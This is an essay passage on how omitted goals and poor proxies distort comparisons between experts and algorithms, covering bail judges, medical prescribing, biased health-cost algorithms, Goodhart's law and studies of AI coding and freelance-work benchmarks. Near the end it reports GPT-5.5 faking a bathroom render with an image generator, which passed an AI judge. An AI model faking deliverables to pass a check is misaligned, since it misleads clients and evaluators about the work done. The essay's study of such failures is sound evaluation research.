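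These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that each clinic has a single β for all its patients, that what a doctor learns from an examination is independent of what the patient's records show, and that doctors know how skilled they are. The single β matters most here. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, note that type 1 diabetes raises the risk of complications, and so the benefit of prescribing, without making an infection more likely. A doctor who prescribes more readily to diabetics for this reason could look less skilled in the model. The results have also changed with the model and sample. In the 2020 version of the paper, Ribers and Ullrich found that giving doctors predictions would cut prescribing by 25.4%, but in the 2023 version they found it would increase prescribing by 3.5%.

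The simulation also assumes that doctors would make full use of the predictions, which is doubtful. Huang and colleagues gave 372 Danish doctors descriptions of patients and asked them to estimate the probability of infection before and after a test result. They told some doctors that the result came from an AI tool and others that it came from a standard urine dipstick, with the same stated accuracy. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third ignored the AI. Because the researchers asked for probabilities as well as treatment decisions, they could observe the difference in beliefs directly instead of inferring it from prescriptions.

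### Goals in practice

There is evidence that judges have goals beyond those in a risk score. Rambachan cites Stevenson and Doleac, who studied risk assessment in Virginia sentencing, on judges' leniency towards younger defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a judge who is lenient towards them will look bad at predicting reoffending. Judges may also be protecting themselves. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. Albright considers this consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions, perhaps because a judge who followed the algorithm is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

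The strongest study of judges who overrule an algorithm is Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025). It covers bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges see a risk score and a recommendation, and often depart from the recommendation. The researchers compared each judge's rate of missed court dates and re-arrests with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. A judge who overruled the algorithm only out of a general preference for leniency would match it on this comparison. But 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. In the 2023 working paper, the researchers estimated that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides at random.

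Equal release rates do not rule out a preference for releasing particular people. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for groups of defendants defined by race, age, education and severity of the charge, and found similar results. Leniency towards the young, for example, is thus an unlikely explanation, but the results provide little evidence about goals that vary within these groups. The less successful judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as overreaction to an uninformative event. It could also reflect fear of being blamed for the next violent crime, which is a poor reason to jail anyone but is a goal rather than a mistaken prediction.

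### Whose payoff counts

Identifying the goal behind a decision helps explain the decision but doesn't justify it. Arnold and colleagues found evidence of racial bias in New York bail decisions, and also evidence that judges used race to predict risk. A judge who requires Black defendants to be lower-risk before releasing them can pass Rambachan's test if the test allows the judge's goals to depend on race. Passing would show that the judge's choices are consistent with accurate predictions, but it wouldn't excuse the prejudice.

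A comparison therefore has to specify whose payoff it uses. The decision-maker's own goals are the right standard for judging whether they predicted badly, or for forecasting what they would do with better predictions. Angelova and colleagues use the law's goal. The judges in their city are legally allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the result measures how well overrides serve that goal. Deciding whether to replace the judges requires looking at society's payoff, which may differ from both the judges' goals and the law's. For example, an elected judge may fear that one notorious crime by a released defendant would hurt their chances of re-election more than many needless jailings would, but the public has no reason to count the judge's re-election as a benefit. Mercy is harder to classify, because many people would value keeping a parent at home even where the law tells a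 bail judge to ignore that consideration. By their standard, a judge who breaks the rule may be making the better decision.

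## When the algorithm's target is only a proxy

Leaving a goal out of a study makes the comparison misleading but harms nobody. If a court lets the algorithm decide, the same omission harms people. In the four-group example, the algorithm would jail all 25 carers.

Three faults are easy to confuse. A comparison can leave out a goal, such as the welfare of jailed parents' children. It can include the goal but measure it with a poor proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal). And a proxy that once tracked its goal well can stop doing so when someone optimises it. Omitting a goal leads to the third fault once an algorithm makes the decisions, because the algorithm will give up any amount of the missing goal for a small improvement in its target.

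### Goals measured badly

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used one that predicted each patient's health costs. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness.

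The problem was using cost as a proxy for need. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. If a system spends $1,000 per unit of illness on white patients and $800 on Black patients, a predicted cost of $8,000 corresponds to 8 units of illness in a white patient and 10 in a Black patient. The algorithm could predict costs perfectly and still direct help to the wrong people. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

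The manufacturer later confirmed the finding on its own data and worked with the researchers on a version that also predicted health. This change removed most of the bias. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule requiring providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

The health systems knew that illness mattered, and the algorithm did not cause the gap between illness and spending. Anyone who evaluated the algorithm only on costs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the problem because they could also compare its scores with a separate measure of health.

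Behaviour can be a poor proxy too. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms that predict what people do when the aim is to learn what they prefer or would conclude after careful thought. In one example, an imaginary "smart" pantry restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner cannot resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags at home. The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat more, and orders bigger bags. More data on the owner's eating would improve this prediction without showing how much the owner wants to eat.

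The same paper discusses systems that read X-rays, which developers usually train on radiologists' diagnoses because independent evidence of what was wrong with the patient is rare. But a tired radiologist may give a diagnosis that differs from their considered judgement. Errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning, yet developers typically don't collect data on how long the radiologist had been working. The success of the "predicted judge" in the bail study suggests that imitating experts can average out some of their random errors. But imitation can't remove errors that most experts make in the same direction, such as forgetting how rare a disease is.

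Training an algorithm to imitate judges would therefore be a poor remedy for omitted payoffs. The algorithm would learn any of the judges' goals that can be inferred from the case file, but also their shared mistakes and prejudices.

### When optimisation spoils the measure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimise it as a target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising an incomplete target is certain to do harm. In their model, a person always prefers more of each of several features of the world, but resources are limited. The person gives a machine a target that counts only some of these features, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the target as far as it can.

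Suppose, for example, that a person's utility is ln x₁ + ln x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two goods and always add up to 10. Each extra unit of a good is then worth less than the one before. The algorithm's target includes only x₁.

| x₁ (the target) | x₂ (left out) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Moving a small amount from x₂ to x₁ changes utility at the rate 1/x₁ − 1/x₂. This rate is positive until the two goods are equal and negative after that, but the target rises the whole time. Someone who checked the results while x₁ was between 2 and 5 would have found the target working well.

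The paper's first theorem is that if the machine settles into a final state, every feature missing from the target will be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could reduce a missing feature slightly, use the freed resources to increase something in the target, and get a higher score.

A missing feature at its minimum isn't always a disaster, however. The main theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee that utility will eventually fall below any chosen level:

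- For every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one missing feature can fall low enough. How low depends on the chosen level of utility.

The example meets both conditions, since utility falls without limit as x₂ approaches zero. If utility were x₁ + x₂, the first condition would fail, because more of one good could always make up for any shortage of the other. Utility would be 10 in every row of the table, and moving resources would do no harm. If instead x₂ could not fall below 3, the machine would have to stop at (7, 3), where utility is 3.04, higher than at the start.

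Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine ways to prevent the harm. If the machine has to keep every feature missing from the target at its starting level, any gain in the target can be a gain in utility. The bail study held one such feature fixed, the racial makeup of the jail population. Doing this for every missing feature is much harder because nobody has a full list. The person can instead revise the target at regular intervals. In the two-good example, the person would tell the machine to increase x₁ until the goods were equal, and then to stop. The paper's guarantee for this approach requires the machine to waste no resources and to change the world slowly enough for the person to react.

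The size of a proxy's errors also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how often the proxy differs greatly from the goal. If extreme differences are common enough, the highest-scoring options may score well mostly because of error, and choosing them can be harmful rather than merely useless.

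### How much of this applies to bail

Re-ranking defendants is a much milder kind of optimisation than the one in the two-good example, where the machine can keep reducing x₂. A release rule can only choose among people whom the police have already arrested, so the most harm it can do to families, compared with the judge, is to jail every carer whom the judge would have released.

The harm in the model also comes from trade-offs, where the target can rise only if something else falls. New York's judges did not yet face such a trade-off among the outcomes researchers could measure, since re-ranking defendants reduced other crimes along with missed court dates.

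Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. Some of these mechanisms apply to bail much more than others.

*Regressional Goodhart* occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated, such as when a basketball team chooses players by height alone. It also applies to bail, because an algorithm that selects for low risk also selects for anything correlated with low risk.

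*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation creates conditions so unusual that the old correlation no longer holds. This is unlikely when the algorithm releases as many people as the judges did, from the same pool.

In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, defendants who miss court are more likely to be arrested for violence, but text-message reminders might improve attendance without reducing violence. Re-ranking mostly avoids this problem because a defendant in jail can neither skip court nor attack someone in the community.

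*Adversarial Goodhart* occurs when people game the proxy. Nobody could game the New York algorithm, because researchers ran it only on past cases. If a court used it, though, prosecutors might file a more serious charge against someone they wanted to keep in jail, since the current charge is one of the algorithm's inputs.

### Automated tests of AI-written code

Omitted payoffs also affect comparisons between today's AI systems and human professionals. Many software benchmarks, for example, rely on automated tests because they are easy to run. These tests check whether code works, but they usually don't check whether other people can read and maintain it.

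*Research Update* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared whether AI-written code passed tests with whether it was ready to use. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The AI's code passed all of the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready for the project to use.

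Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other problems with code quality. One had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four. The human developers had also worked on documentation and tests, and a comparison based only on passing tests would not count that work.

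Submissions that passed the tests had most of the other faults about as often as those that failed, which suggests that test results are a poor guide to the missing goals. But the sample was small, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR also suggests that AI developers may be widening the gap by training models on tasks that a computer can score automatically. That would be an example of Goodhart's law, but this experiment did not test whether training has that effect.

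METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a later, larger study. A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 submissions by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

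The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some failed to solve the problem.

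Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, and almost a third of it would have come from holding the AI to a standard that accepted human work did not always meet either. Even the adjusted comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, which had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

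### Judging the whole piece of work

People can also judge the finished product as a client would. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, including animations, architectural plans and product designs. Each came with the original instructions and a professional's finished work. Half had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

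In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the improvement came from better tools around the models, such as a second AI that criticises each draft. The newer Fable 5.2 probably does even better, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

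Checklists and overall judgements can still give very different impressions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI models on real tasks from their own workplace, the research institute Epoch AI. The two leading models averaged 65% on the rubric. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, but none met the institute's standard for an employee.

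Human evaluation is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models, whose combined success rate was 3.3%. The judge then overrated newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's when they passed 8.3%. This resembles extremal Goodhart, because the judge's scores matched human opinion only for the kind of work used to calibrate it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. Detecting the fake required opening and inspecting the 3D model, which an AI judge won't do if it can't reliably operate the software. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing models with one another but not with professionals.

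Even the human evaluations leave out some goals. The index excludes projects that involve talking with the client or working in a team, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also treats all failures alike. A client will notice a corrupted file immediately but may start building from a convincing picture of a bathroom that doesn't match the 3D model. An agent that succeeds more often could therefore be the worse choice if its failures are harder to spot.
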